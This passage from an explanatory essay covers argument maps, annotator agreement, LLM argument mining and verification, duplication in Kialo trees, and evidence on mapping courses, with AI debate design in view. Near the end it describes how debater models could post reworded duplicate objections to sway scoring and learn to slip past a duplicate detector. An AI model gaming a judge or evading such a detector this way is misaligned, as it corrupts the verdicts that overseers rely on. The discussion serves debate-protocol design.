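Finally, the mapper has to decide whether an objection attacks a claim or the step to it. This choice matters in the bridge dispute if Alice has a second reason, such as a load test the bridge passed after the flood. If the mapper aims D at the claim that the bridge is sound, D counts against that claim whatever else supports it. But D is an undercutter, so the right target is the step from the engineer's report, which leaves the load test untouched, and the test can still support A. The Princeton conventions have no separate sign for an attack on a step, but a mapper can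 write "the engineer had no reason to mislead" in a dashed box and place D against that.

The Princeton students often got these decisions wrong, even with weekly feedback. Cullen and colleagues list common errors, including drawing joint premises as independent reasons or the reverse, adding unnecessary premises and leaving out important assumptions.

### How far trained annotators agree

Researchers measure the reliability of such decisions by having several people analyse the same text. Raw agreement can mislead, so they usually report kappa, which corrects for luck:

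κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Values from about 0.4 to 0.6 conventionally count as moderate. The correction for chance can be large. Stab and Gurevych's annotators marked only 0.9% of the possible pairs of statements as attacks. If they had picked that many pairs at random, they would still have agreed about 98.2% of the time, because they would all have left most pairs unmarked. They actually agreed 99.6% of the time, which is roughly three quarters of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

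Krippendorff's alpha uses much the same scale, and its "unitized" version also counts disagreements about where a claim starts and ends. The Combined Argument Similarity Score (CASS) combines separate scores for dividing the text, linking the pieces and labelling what the speaker was doing. Scores from different measures are only roughly comparable.

The essay annotators had 31 pages of guidelines, and three annotators analysed the same 80 essays. *A School Student Essay Corpus for Analyzing Interactions of Argumentative Structure* covers younger writers, and *Towards Comprehensive Argument Analysis in Education* covers Chinese essays.

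For the 2024 school corpus and the 2025 Chinese corpus, agreement on the links was measured separately from agreement on the pieces they join.

Less orderly texts come from the web and television. *Argumentation Mining in User-Generated Web Discourse* (2016) covers comments, forum posts, blogs and articles about education, and *End-to-End Argument Mining for Discussion Threads Based on Parallel Constrained Pointer Architecture* (2018) covers civic discussions. *QT30* (Hautli-Janisz, Kikteva and colleagues, 2022) presents the largest corpus of spoken debate, drawn from 30 episodes of the BBC programme *Question Time*. More than 60 students took a 15-hour training course, and the 38 who performed best annotated 19,842 utterances.

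| Texts | What the annotators decided | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasive essays (Stab and Gurevych) | Which sentences contain claims; premises | κ = 0.64; 0.83 |
| The same essays | Which pairs are supports; attacks | κ = 0.71; 0.74 |
| School essays (2024 corpus) | Components; links | α = 0.81; 0.58 |
| Chinese essays (2025 corpus) | Boundaries; links | κ = 0.95; 0.68 |
| Civic discussions (2018 corpus) | Links, in the first round | κ = 0.42 |
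| Web comments and forum posts (2016 corpus) | Parts of the argument and their boundaries | unitized α = 0.60 |
| Blogs and articles (2016 corpus) | The same | unitized α = 0.09 |
| Broadcast debate (Hautli-Janisz and colleagues) | Segments, links and speakers' purposes | CASS = 0.56 |

In the school and Chinese essays, annotators agreed more about the pieces of an argument than about the links between them, and a semantics uses those links to determine which arguments to accept. Agreement also depends on the kind of text. Student essays tend to follow a standard plan, while blogs and articles are less orderly, although the 0.09 figure comes from only eight blogs and eight articles.

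The most worrying web result for debate is the poor agreement on objections and the replies to them. In comments and forum posts, unitized alpha was 0.69 for premises but 0.37 for opposing views and 0.08 for the author's answers to them. An answer to an objection also supports the author's claim, so annotators could easily label it as a premise. Essay annotators didn't have this trouble with attacks, perhaps because students signal them with words like "admittedly" and "however".

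Very short texts are a useful comparison because they leave less room for confusion. In an experiment described in the 2016 web study, 26 people with little training analysed 23 short German texts, each written to contain one central claim, two premises and one objection. Expert annotators later agreed with each other more closely on an extended version of the same collection. Training therefore helps, but these "microtexts" are much tidier than anything a debater is likely to write.

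### Mistakes and honest differences

A low agreement score can mean that annotators were careless or that the text allows more than one graph. To distinguish these cases, Hautli-Janisz, Schad and Reed (2022), in *Disagreement space in argument analysis*, compared pairs of analyses of the same *Question Time* excerpts. Some differences were errors that a careful second reader can correct. One annotator expanded "It is deep hypocrisy" into a claim that the politician Robert Buckland was hypocritical, when the speaker meant that it was hypocritical to let footballers and VIPs into the country without quarantine. Other annotators drew an arrow from conclusion to premise.

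Some other cases are ambiguous enough that a second reader cannot settle them. One speaker said that people feel forgotten, feel let down, and feel their opportunities are not what they were. Two analysts disagreed about whether any of these statements was a reason for another or they all made the same point. An argumentation semantics would treat the two resulting graphs differently, since refuting a reason removes one support for a claim, whereas refuting a restatement contradicts the claim itself.

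Lindahl (2024), in *Disagreement in Argumentation Annotation*, found that much of the disagreement in two Swedish corpora came from equally plausible readings. Annotators can also mark the same words but read them differently. Three annotators marked exactly the same words in a forum post about whether a three-year-old should be grateful to a step-parent. In their summaries, one wrote that the child had nothing to be grateful for, and another that the child was too young to understand the sacrifice. Listing what the step-parent had done could refute the first reason but would not answer the second.

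Showing annotators each other's work is one way to separate errors from honest differences. In *A Corpus of Deep Argumentative Structures as an Explanation to Argumentative Relations* (2017), two annotators explained why one statement supported or attacked another, and their explanations matched in 46.3% of 270 cases. They then reviewed each other's explanations in 146 cases of disagreement. One accepted 56 and was unsure about 21, while the other accepted 55 and was unsure about 39. Each annotator therefore found the other's explanation acceptable in more than a third of the disagreements.

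The choice of annotators can matter as much as the text. Pastor and Oostdijk had five people look for unstated premises and conclusions in 1,482 tweets about immigration and COVID-19. Agreement between annotators (alpha) ranged from 0.22 to 0.75 across batches, depending mostly on who was on the team. For one tweet about false data and children's vaccines, one annotator supplied a premise about why the false data called for action, another supplied one about political control, and a third thought nothing was missing.

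Disagreement among annotators can be informative. Pastor and Oostdijk trained one model on majority votes and another on estimated probabilities that kept the annotators' uncertainty. On 149 new tweets, the first model found 61% of the incomplete arguments and the second found 71%. They call the result preliminary because the two models also had different training objectives.

A debate judge could likewise keep several graphs of a disputed passage and compute the verdict on each. If A wins on every graph, the ambiguity doesn't affect the outcome. If the verdicts differ, the judge can ask the debater what the passage meant, which annotators of old tweets cannot do. The judge would be wise to ask before anyone computes the verdicts, because a debater who knows which reading wins has a reason to choose it.

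### How well language models do it

Argument mining is the automatic extraction of argument graphs from text. Language models have made it much easier to build a mining system without special training data, but Vink and colleagues conclude that users still need to inspect and correct the output. *ArgBench* (2026), which combines 46 existing tests of argument skills, finds that larger models are better at mining.

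Pirozelli, Rocha and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining*, split the task into a series of prompts. Their system lists the claims, merges those that overlap, finds the main conclusion, and then works outwards from it, identifying what supports or attacks each claim. Optional steps sort premises into joint and independent, add unstated premises, and separate attacks on claims from attacks on inference steps. They ran it with GPT-5 and two other OpenAI models, all well behind the best models of late 2026.

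The system found the main conclusion 92.5% of the time on 42 short arguments from a textbook. It got 80.6% of the links right when its graph shared at least two components with the textbook's. Two annotators gave its handling of unstated premises, joint premises and undercutters average scores of 2.85 to 2.90 out of 3, but only eight of the arguments contained undercutters.

On the persuasive essays, the same system scored only 0.4 out of 100 for links, compared with 55.7 for a specialised system from 2022. This was partly because the test accepted a component only if it matched the annotators' wording exactly, so a slightly different boundary made every link to it count as wrong. But even when the researchers supplied the correct components, the score for links rose only to 22.9. On shorter medical abstracts, the system reached 51.5 with the components supplied. Its graphs also varied considerably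 from one run to the next, so a judge should not rely on a single run.

The system does not allow loops, so once it has examined a claim, it cannot use that claim to attack another. The order in which it examines claims could therefore decide a debate. If it examines the diver's report first and records the sonar survey as an attack on it, it cannot also record the report as an attack on the survey. The survey then has no attacker, and A loses a dispute that grounded semantics would have left undecided.

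Developers often ask a second language model to check the graph. In *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation*, Bąba and Chudziak (2026) tested this in October 2026 with 112 microtexts that people had already graphed. They made copies of the graphs and damaged each copy by removing a required field, duplicating an identifier, pointing a link at something that didn't exist, or creating a loop of support links. A reviewer based on Gemini 3.7 Flash examined each of the 404 damaged graphs and 112 originals three times.

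The reviewer caught between 96% and 100% of each kind of damage in at least one of the three runs, but it wrongly flagged the structure of 11 of the 112 correct graphs. Its verdict changed between identical requests for 6.2% of the correct graphs. It wrongly flagged 13.8% of the correct graphs that contained undercutters and 5.6% of the rest, partly because it misclassified premises that block an argument as supporting it. A simple program found all the damage with no false alarms, and took about a millisecond, compared with nearly three seconds for the reviewer.

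Bąba and Chudziak therefore propose checking graphs in layers. A program checks the format of every graph, and a solver then computes whether the main claim survives. A language model reviews only what those tools can't decide, models debate the cases that remain uncertain, and people settle whatever is left. The solver would also flag any graph whose main claim comes out undecided or defeated. This warning is sensible for an essay, since its author presumably thinks the claim survives, but in a debate the main claim may be rightly defeated.

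The experiment's near-perfect detection rates come from graphs of only three to ten nodes, and all the damage was structural. A graph that wrongly merges B and D has valid fields, working links and no loops, so it would pass the program's format checks, and the solver would still find that A wins. Only a reader who compares the graph with the paragraph can see that the diver never answered the allegation about the builder.

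### Whether real disagreements fit in boxes

In *Your Attempt To Solve Debate Will Not Work* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander argues that better extraction would not fix argument maps. His example is the claim that COVID lockdowns hurt the economy. Even if true, this doesn't establish whether lockdowns are bad. Someone would still have to estimate the size of the harm, weigh it against the other costs and benefits of a particular policy, and decide how to compare different people's interests. Someone else might object on civil rights grounds whatever the totals. Alexander doubts that more boxes would help much, because they present a matter of degree as a chain of logic.

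He also thinks that disputes rarely depend on a false fact or a named fallacy, since people whose factual claim is refuted usually keep arguing on other grounds. He recalls a panel on why people disagree about AI risk. The closest it came to an answer was that some people give a lot of weight to a theoretical argument for an intelligence explosion, while others distrust theory and expect slow change. His remaining, practical objections are that few people want to argue more carefully online and that he has seen about a dozen such projects fail.

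Jamie Joyce, who runs the non-profit Society Library, replied in *Your Attempt To Refute Argument Maps Will Not Work*. Joyce notes that Claude rewrote the reply in Alexander's style, so the wording may not be Joyce's, but the figures describe the Society Library's work. The main example is a map of the debate over Diablo Canyon, California's last nuclear power plant. Researchers spent about 8,000 hours extracting 5,862 arguments, claims and pieces of evidence from more than 5,000 references, or about 80 minutes per item. The map is too large to display at once and was still unfinished when the grant ran out.

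Joyce thinks a map should contain the questions that follow from "lockdowns hurt the economy", each with its own node, evidence and objections. The Society Library uses more than 20 kinds of link, including "qualifies", "presupposes" and "makes less probable", and its software can also represent probabilities. Joyce sees the users as people outside the argument, such as a council member who has to vote tomorrow.

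Alexander is right that supports and attacks alone can't settle whether a choice's benefits outweigh its harms. If Alice proves that the bridge is probably sound, the town still has to compare a small risk of collapse with months of detours, and an arrow doesn't record the size of either. Joyce concedes that real disputes usually depend on how to weigh different kinds of evidence. Richer links let mappers state the problem more precisely, but "makes less probable" doesn't specify by how much, and a semantics needs a rule for every type. More types also give mappers more to disagree about. In Pastor and Oostdijk's tweets, agreement (alpha) was 0.52 on whether part of an argument was missing, but 0.45 when annotators also had to agree on whether the missing part was a premise or a conclusion.

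There is much less evidence for Alexander's claim that simple maps make people think worse. A dozen failed projects are evidence that such products struggle to find users, but they don't show that maps mislead readers. The shortage of users also matters little for AI debate, because designers can require the debaters to supply a graph. And a debater in Irving and colleagues' original design could not drop a refuted fact and carry on, because switching arguments means losing.

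The Diablo Canyon map shows that a patient team can record a large public controversy in far more detail than Alexander's diagrams allow. Joyce names several kinds of user, including a mediator and a think tank, but gives no evidence that they made better decisions than they would have with a written briefing, and no figure for how often two mappers would draw the same graph from the same references. That figure matters more as the maps grow. Joyce reports that the Society Library now uses AI to build maps ten times the size of the Diablo Canyon one, which would take people about 80,000 hours to make by hand at the earlier pace. People could realistically check only a sample of the links in a map that large, so they could miss a mistake like merging B and D.

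## Sprawl, duplication and shallow branches in crowd-built trees

One organisation built the Diablo Canyon map and could have its researchers work on any gap they found. On Kialo, members of the public add whatever claims they like, so a tree grows wherever people choose to argue. Some branches become very long, others stop after one reply, and the same claim can appear in several places. These faults can change which claims count as accepted under a given argumentation semantics.

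### How a crowd builds a tree

On Kialo, users mark each claim they add as a pro or a con. The mark shows only how the claim bears on the one directly above it. In a discussion of whether to reopen the bridge, the diver's report would be marked as a con under the objection it answers, even though it supports the thesis. Each claim except the thesis replies to exactly one other, so the discussion forms a tree (Agarwal and Young, 2022, *GraphNLI*). Users rate claims' impact on a five-point scale and can suggest better wording, which the discussion's moderators accept or reject.

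The Deliberatorium, a system from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology formerly called the Collaboratorium, is stricter. *The MIT Collaboratorium* (Klein, 2007) sets the rule that no point may appear twice. Contributors must break their thoughts into single points, search the map for each one, and add only what is new. Moderators then certify well-formed posts, and ordinary readers see only those.

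Klein (2011) reports in *The MIT Deliberatorium* on a December 2007 trial that produced about 3,000 posts and 2,000 comments. Moderators certified about 1,900 of the posts. About two thirds of the posts needed no changes before certification, and authors needed 35% less help after the first weeks, but the trial still needed one moderator for every 20 active authors. Iandoli and Zollo (2010) apparently describe the same trial in *Mediating debate through on-line large-scale argumentation*, reporting that 160 people covered the topic quickly and thoroughly in three weeks. Much of their communication took place outside the map, possibly because the format left no room for ordinary conversation.

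A later trial compared the Deliberatorium with a web forum. More than 400 members of the Italian Democratic Party took part, discussing reform of the electoral law, according to *Enabling Deliberations in a Political Party Using Large-Scale Argumentation* (Klein, Spada and Calabretta). Published accounts of the results differ. *Supporting Argumentation in Online Political Debate* (Iandoli, Quinto and colleagues, 2018) found that the forum produced more activity and more ideas, and that its users thought better of the collaboration. Klein, Spada and Paulson later wrote that map users stayed about as engaged as forum users and interacted more, though they found the map less intuitive. It would be unwise to rely much on either account of activity levels.

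D-BAS, from the University of Düsseldorf, shows users one argument at a time instead of the map, asks how they respond, and adds any new statement to a shared graph. In May 2017, computer science students used it to discuss their overcrowded degree programme. Krauthoff, Meter and Mauve counted 318 visitors, 47 of whom logged in, and 255 new statements (*Dialog-Based Online Argumentation*).

### The size and shape of the trees

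*Who has the last word?* (Boschi, Young and colleagues, 2019) gives the most detailed picture of Kialo. Its later version uses a snapshot from 28 January 2020 containing 1,560 discussions, nearly everything on the site at the time. Removing trees with fewer than 20 claims and discussions with missing text or deleted branches left 1,511 trees. The median tree had 68 claims and the mean was 204, with a standard deviation of 463, so a few very large discussions account for a large share of the claims. In most trees, between 40% and 60% of the replies were supports.

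A change to Kialo's software ended that data collection, but another group collected 1,628 discussions up to 26 June 2020. *Learning From Revisions* (Skitalinskaya, Klaff and Wachsmuth, 2021) used them to study edits. It reports 124,312 claims and 210,222 revisions, an average of 1.7 per claim, and one claim had 36 versions. The January snapshot implies about 308,000 claims in total, so the 124,312 are probably only the claims that somebody had edited. If so, the average across all claims would be nearer 0.7 revisions.

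Two annotators judged 315 of the edits and agreed that 93% improved the claim and 2% made it worse. But nearly all the labelled edits clarified wording, corrected the language or fixed links to sources in existing claims, so they don't show whether anyone added the missing ones.

A tree of 204 claims has 203 replies, so the average claim gets just under one reply whatever the tree's shape. If claims with replies have three on average, two thirds of all claims have none. A large share of unanswered claims is therefore not a sign of neglect by itself. Their position does matter. Boschi and colleagues found that claims deep in balanced Kialo discussions get fewer replies, perhaps because users tire. The D-BAS graph was also shallow. Most of the students' proposals attracted more than ten statements, but the chains of argument beneath them were only three or four long on average.

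### One claim, two parents

Kialo's help page *Avoiding Duplicate Claims* defines duplicates as claims that argue for the same point, however they are worded. People often create them because they can't tell what is already there. Klein points out that the same uncertainty leads some people to withhold an idea because they assume somebody has already posted it. Repetition can take a lot of work to clean up. Google's Project 10 to the 100 received 150,000 ideas from the public, and Klein reports that sorting them took 3,000 volunteers and nine extra months.

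Other duplicates come from the tree format itself. Suppose again that one clerk supplied both the diver's report and the invoice, and Bob claims that this clerk has forged documents before. Call this claim G. It attacks both C and E, but a tree allows it only one parent, so Bob has to post it twice. Alice has a complete answer, H: the forger was a different clerk with the same name. If she posts H under only one copy of G, the tree looks like this:

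A – B – C – G – H
A – D – E – G

On the first line, H defeats G, so C stands and defeats B. On the second, G is unanswered, so E falls, D stands and A is rejected. G is therefore refuted in one place and accepted in another, although H answers it equally well in both. If G were a single node with arrows to C and E, one attack from H would defeat it on both lines and A would stand.

In general, a tree needs a copy of a claim for every path from that claim to the thesis. If a claim bears on two others, and each of those bears on two more, the tree needs four copies of the claim and four of every reply to it.

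According to Kialo's *Moving/Linking a Claim*, a user can avoid this problem by linking a claim into several places, so that any change to the claim or to the claims beneath it appears in all of them. Alice's answer would then reach both copies of G. However, Jeuris (2018) reported in *Socratrees* that people hardly used the feature. He argues that a statement can be reused only if it makes sense outside the discussion where it first appeared. For example, "He has done this before" makes sense as a reply to a claim about the clerk, but not on its own.

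Some indirect evidence suggests that Kialo claims depend on the claims around them, even though moderators expect them to be self-contained. Agarwal and Young trained a model to predict whether a reply supports or attacks the claim above it. The model was more accurate, at 83%, when its input also included claims further up the branch, and those claims helped more than neighbouring replies did.

### What one copy does to the bridge

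Suppose someone adds a reworded copy of B to the original bridge dispute: "the engineer hasn't seen the bridge since the water rose". Alice may answer it with a copy of C, or she may overlook it. With every base strength at 0.5, DF-QuAD gives A

0.5 × 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.211 if she answers the copy, and
0.5 × 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.141 if she overlooks it.

| | Grounded semantics | DF-QuAD | Quadratic energy |
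|---|---|---|---|
| Original tree | A accepted | 0.281 | 0.305 |
| Copy of B, answered | A accepted | 0.211 | 0.205 |
| Copy of B, overlooked | A rejected | 0.141 | 0.186 |

The copied objection adds no information, so it shouldn't change A's score. The score falls because the formula counts the copy as a separate objection. A verified reply prevents this. If the reply C and its copy both have a strength of 1, DF-QuAD gives A a score of 0.375 with or without the copied objection.

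Under grounded semantics, answered copies of an objection don't affect the result, however many there are, but a single unanswered copy reverses it. If there are 20 copies and Alice has a 5% chance of missing each one, she answers them all only 36% of the time. Under the numerical formulas, one missed copy matters less but repetition matters more, so Alice can also gain by posting the same support for A several times.

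### Reading only part of a tree

Few people read all of a discussion with hundreds of claims, so Boschi and colleagues ask where a reader with limited time would find the accepted claims. They use grounded semantics with a strict treatment of support, under which a claim is accepted only if every supporting reply is accepted and every attacking reply is rejected. A claim with no replies is accepted by default.

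Let q be the probability that a reply is a support, and let p(k|h) be the probability that a claim h levels below the thesis has k replies. The probability that such a claim stands is

pₕ = Σₖ p(k|h) × [q pₕ₊₁ + (1 − q)(1 − pₕ₊₁)]ᵏ.

The term in square brackets is the probability that any one reply leaves the claim standing, either because it is a support that stands or an attack that fails. Claims at the deepest level have no replies, so they stand with probability 1, and the calculation works upwards from there.

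Boschi and colleagues prove that if claims at every level above the deepest tend to get the same number of replies, the result depends on whether q is below, at or above one half. The table shows their formula's results for one of the cases they simulated, a tree with eight levels below the thesis and a random number of replies per claim, averaging two.

| Levels below the thesis | 90% attacks | Half and half | 90% supports |
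|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (deepest) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 7 | 0.17 | 0.37 | 0.82 |
| 6 | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| 0 (the thesis) | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.25 |

When most replies are attacks, the probabilities alternate from level to level, because the deepest claims defeat most of the claims directly above them, which rescues many of the claims one level higher. When most replies are supports, a claim near the top has a lot of discussion beneath it, and one successful attack anywhere along a chain of supports defeats every claim above it in the chain.

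The bottom row shows an odd result: the thesis is more likely to stand when 90% of the replies in the tree are attacks than when 90% are supports. The strict rule about support causes this. Suppose Alice supports A by adding that the mayor drove across the bridge yesterday, and Bob shows that the mayor was abroad. Under the rule, A falls, although it never depended on the mayor. Boschi and colleagues accept that the rule treats support almost as a logical necessity, and defend it as a sceptical stance for places where people have little reason to trust each other. It would be a poor rule for AI debate, because Bob could defeat A by posting a feeble support for it himself and then refuting that support.

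In real Kialo trees, the number of replies varies from level to level, and in most of them these patterns disappear. The share of justified claims at each level closely follows the share of unanswered claims, so a "justified" claim on Kialo is often just one that nobody has answered yet. Artificial trees behave the same way when new replies tend to go to claims that already have many.

Boschi and colleagues then left unanswered claims out of the count. In balanced discussions, the chance that one of the remaining claims stands is roughly (1/2)ᵏ, where k is the average number of replies at that level. The chance is 50% when k is 1 and 12.5% when k is 3. Scrutiny makes a claim less likely to stand, but the unanswered claims still determine which of the answered ones stand.

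A reader who stops partway down makes a related mistake, because the lowest claims she has read all seem unanswered. In the bridge dispute, someone who reads only the direct replies to A sees two objections and rejects it, while someone who reads one level further accepts it. If the branch she skips contains the overlooked copy of B, she accepts A when reading the full tree would lead her to reject it.

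For supportive discussions, Boschi and colleagues suggest starting with the deepest and newest claims, since the argumentation semantics accepts more of them. This is good advice for predicting which claims will be accepted, but it is less useful for finding claims that have survived criticism, because the deepest claims have been challenged least.

They also suggest making single replies less powerful. For example, a claim could stand if most of its replies are either successful supports or failed attacks. An overlooked copy would then do less damage, but debaters could easily abuse the rule. Suppose there is no invoice, so D is unanswered and only B has failed. One failed attack out of two isn't a majority, so A falls. Alice could get a friend to post a silly objection and then refute it. Two of the three attacks would have failed, so A would stand even though no one had answered the allegation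 about the builder.

### Removing copies and what it costs

Duplicates are easiest to stop before anyone posts them. As a user types, Kialo lists the existing claims with the most similar text, though it warns that the list is incomplete. Klein (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, says that software can do most of this checking by comparing text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a passage's meaning.

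However, claims with similar wording can make different points. "The builder paid the engineer" and "the county paid the engineer" differ by one word but support opposite sides. Merging two different claims by mistake can also do more harm than leaving a duplicate in place. If the software merges "the report predates the flood" with "the report predates the new weight limit", the diver's check seems to answer both, and the town may forget to ask about lorries.

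People can do the merging instead. In D-BAS, any participant could flag a duplicate and others voted on it. The students flagged five, all genuine, and Krauthoff and colleagues found no obvious duplicates left at the end. The result is encouraging, but the discussion was small and friendly, and the researchers expect a controversial topic to strain the system more. In a debate, Bob would have a reason to vote against merging his own duplicates.

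Neutral moderators avoid that conflict of interest, but at the Deliberatorium's ratio, 160 active authors need eight of them. They also have a lot of power, because moving a claim to a different parent changes what it attacks. Deliberatorium moderators are supposed to stay neutral about content, but deciding whether two objections make the same point requires judging content.

Links across branches keep the copies of a claim consistent without deleting any, but an edit that improves the claim in one place may make it worse in another. The links also turn the tree into a graph that may contain loops. If it does, the choice of semantics matters again.

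Another approach keeps the copies and corrects the score. *An Adjustment Function For Dealing With Similarities* (2020) treats similarity between attackers as redundancy and reduces their strengths before the formula combines them. Amgoud and David develop general principles for such methods in *A General Setting for Gradual Semantics Dealing with Similarity*. If B and its answered copy count as one attacker, A's score returns to 0.281. If Alice has overlooked the copy, the two versions of B have different strengths, and the correction has to use one of them. A then scores 0.281 with the weaker version or 0.188 with the stronger. Someone also has to judge how similar the arguments are, as merging requires too.

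A limit on the number of claims needs no such judgement. Each time Bob repeats an old objection, he has one fewer claim left for a new one. But Alice has to use her own moves to answer the copies, so a limit that is too tight could leave D unanswered even though she has the invoice.

### From volunteers to AI debaters

Klein points out that volunteers need time and skill to write well-formed arguments for a map, while the benefits go mostly to other people later. This explains many of the faults in crowd-built trees, and designers of AI debate can avoid most of them. They can require a model to search the whole tree before it adds a claim, to link to existing claims rather than copy them, and to write claims that make sense on their own. A model can also keep extending a branch that a volunteer might lose interest in after three replies, and it should overlook far fewer duplicates.

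Other faults would remain. Every debate has to stop somewhere, so a claim may be left unanswered because it is unanswerable or because time ran out. Two models, like two people, may also give different answers about whether a reworded objection is new.

Duplication would probably get worse, because debaters would use it as a tactic. A volunteer who repeats an objection has usually failed to find the original. Bob can write copies deliberately with almost no effort, and under DF-QuAD they lower A's score even after Alice answers them. Automatic detection would help at first, but if Bob trains against a detector, he may learn to write copies that it misses. Alice can write answers just as easily, but people can't check the tree as easily as the models can add to it. Two models could easily produce as many posts in an hour as the 160 people in the Deliberatorium trial did in three weeks.

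A format can reduce bad behaviour by removing the reward for it. Klein argues that people on forums become more extreme because new posts bury theirs, whereas on a map each idea appears once, beside its rivals. He tested this by randomly assigning people to a forum or the Deliberatorium, with over 400 in each group, to discuss eight newspaper articles without moderators. On a scale from 0 to 1, an automatic measure of toxicity averaged 0.19 for the 915 forum posts and 0.14 for the 812 map posts. The difference was modest, and the experiment did not measure whether people reached better conclusions. The reasoning still applies to debaters whose only reward is winning, since they will repeat themselves whenever it helps them win. Before training begins, designers can check whether repetition helps by adding reworded copies of arguments to finished trees and seeing if the verdict changes.

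## Whether argument mapping improves human reasoning

A tree with no duplicates or gaps is useful to a judge only if people reason better with it than without it. Advocates of argument mapping say that maps improve thinking. This could mean that a course in mapping gives students a lasting skill, that drawing a map helps someone with the case they are working on, or that reading someone else's map helps a judge reach a verdict. Researchers have mostly studied courses, whereas the judge of an AI debate would probably read a map that the debaters had drawn.

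### Courses in mapping

In the late 1990s, the Reason Project at the University of Melbourne began teaching critical thinking through extensive practice in argument mapping. Its program Reason!Able, and later the successor Rationale, let students change a diagram without redrawing it by hand. The most common exercise is to map the argument in a short text. *Using Argument Mapping to Improve Critical Thinking Skills* (van Gelder, 2015) reports that this can be surprisingly difficult even for philosophers. Students also map their own arguments and turn finished maps back into prose.

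The same chapter pools 26 studies that tested students before and after a one-semester course based on mapping. Because the studies used different tests, van Gelder converted each gain into an effect size,

d = (average score after − average score before) / standard deviation of the scores.

The standard deviation measures how widely students' scores vary. If the scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.7 standard deviations would move a student from the middle of the class to a score higher than about 76% of the original scores.

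| What the students did | Effect size |
|---|---|
| A semester of college, with no special teaching | about 0.11 |
| Critical-thinking teaching of any kind | 0.34 |
| A course based on mapping (26 studies) | about 0.7 |
| The 15 of those courses with the most intensive mapping | 0.85 |

If all the studies had been the same size, the 11 less intensive courses would have averaged about 0.5.

These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because they compare students in different studies, who had different teachers and often took different tests. By 2015 nobody had run a large trial that randomly assigned students to a course with maps or a similar course without them. The baseline of 0.34 also mixes strong and weak study designs. Clearing House Unterricht's *Critical Thinking as an Instructional Goal* (2023) gives newer figures, from a 2015 meta-analysis of critical-thinking teaching. The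 average effect was 0.39 in studies that only tested one group before and after, and 0.30 in true experiments. The fairest comparison for the mapping courses is 0.39, which reduces their lead to about 0.3. Their own figure would probably fall somewhat in stricter trials too.

A more basic difficulty is that the Melbourne method combines extensive practice with mapping software, which makes it hard to tell how much the maps help. In a blog post about attempts to replicate the method, van Gelder puts "LOTS of practice" first and mapping software second, and complains that other researchers keep the maps but cut the practice. This may well be why their results were weaker, since the intensive courses in the pooled analysis did best. If so, an equally intensive course without maps might do nearly as well. Blaming every weak result on too little practice also makes the method hard to test.

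The Princeton seminar study dealt with some of these problems. Cullen and colleagues taught 105 first-year students between 2013 and 2017, using the web-based program MindMup, and recruited 56 other first-year students as a comparison group. They tried especially to recruit students who had wanted to take the seminar but could not get a place. Both groups answered logical-reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, at the start and end of the semester. The seminar students improved by 2.6 questions and the others by about 0.5, a difference of d = 0.71. A grader also marked essays by 15 seminar students and 44 students from a lecture course, without knowing who had written them. The seminar students' essays scored higher, by d = 0.87.

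Students were not assigned at random, and those in the seminar started with somewhat lower scores, which left them more room to improve. Adjusting for starting scores reduces their advantage from 2.1 questions to 1.5. Boggess and Bendit-Shtull, in *Analysis of Argument Visualization Study*, reanalysed the data with several methods for comparing similar students and estimated the advantage at 1.38 to 1.66 questions. The advantage therefore remains after adjusting for recorded differences, but they also calculated that an unrecorded trait could explain it if the trait made students 1.6 times as likely to take the seminar. For instance, students who felt weak at logic may have been keener to enrol and may also have had more to gain.

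Even if the groups had been perfectly matched, the study would not show that the maps caused the improvement. The seminar students spent an average of 5.5 hours a week on problem sets, or about 66 hours over 12 weeks. They worked through real philosophy papers in small groups, got detailed feedback, and revised their maps before handing them in. The comparison group had no training in analysing arguments. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot say how much of the improvement came from visualisation. Finding out would require a comparison with an equally demanding seminar in which students analysed the same papers in prose.

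The size of the gain also depends on the test. Most earlier studies used the California Critical Thinking Skills Test, which Cullen and colleagues consider a poor measure. In studies where students took both that test and LSAT questions, the effects on the LSAT questions were a third as large. At that rate, a gain of 0.7 on the California test would correspond to about 0.23 on the LSAT. The 0.71 gain at Princeton on the harder LSAT questions is therefore unusual, and it would be much more convincing if another university replicated it.

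*The Evaluation of Argument Mapping as a Learning Tool* (Dwyer, 2011) compared a six-week critical-thinking course taught with argument maps, the same kind of course taught with hierarchical outlines, and no course. An outline is an indented list of claims, so, like a map, it shows which claim belongs under which. Both taught groups did better than the untaught students on inductive reasoning. In a later online course, students who learned with maps did better than untaught students on critical thinking overall, but that study had no outlining group. The courses seem to help, but these comparisons give little reason to prefer maps to outlines.

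Researchers have since published many more studies but have not run the missing trial. *Charting the field* (2025) reviews 45 studies of argument visualisation in higher education, 10 of which used Rationale. Of the 45, 34 were quasi-experiments and 26 had fewer than 50 participants. The review describes robust evidence as "scarce and limited". A May 2026 meta-analysis found benefits for learning, particularly among multilingual students, according to FDU, one author's university. Those benefits could come partly from the teaching that accompanies the tools.

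### Drawing a map of the case at hand

Mapping a particular dispute might help even someone who never takes a course. Dwyer tested a limited version of this idea with 136 students, who read a text arguing for and against a US Supreme Court decision on the right to bear arms. One group copied 12 claims from the text into the empty boxes of a partly completed argument map. Another copied them into the empty lines of an outline, and a third summarised the same part of the text on a blank page. On a memory test marked out of 24, the map group averaged 9.4, the outline group 7.8 and the summary group 4.8. The difference between the map and outline groups was not statistically significant.

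The summary group had a harder job, because the other groups were given most of the structure. Remembering an argument is also just a small part of judging it. Someone could recall every word of the objection that the builder had paid the engineer without noticing that nobody had answered it.

Maps may also help people write. *Charting the field* describes a study in which 190 Chinese undergraduates learning English planned essays with a program called Dialectical Map and produced better arguments. This is useful evidence about planning one's own arguments, but a debate judge has to assess arguments that other people chose.

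The results for group discussion are weaker. Clearing House Unterricht's *Does computer-supported collaborative learning promote students’ argumentation skills and knowledge acquisition?* summarises a 2014 meta-analysis of 12 studies with 1,235 learners. Only two of the studies tested argument maps, and their average effect on the quality of argument was 0.17, which was not significant. Five studies tested collaboration scripts, which tell people what role to take and what to do next, and found an average effect of 0.91. Two studies are too few to dismiss maps, but the contrast suggests that designers should attend as much to the order of moves as to the diagram. The dispute games are closer to scripts than to maps because they have rules about who must answer what.

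### Structured techniques in intelligence analysis

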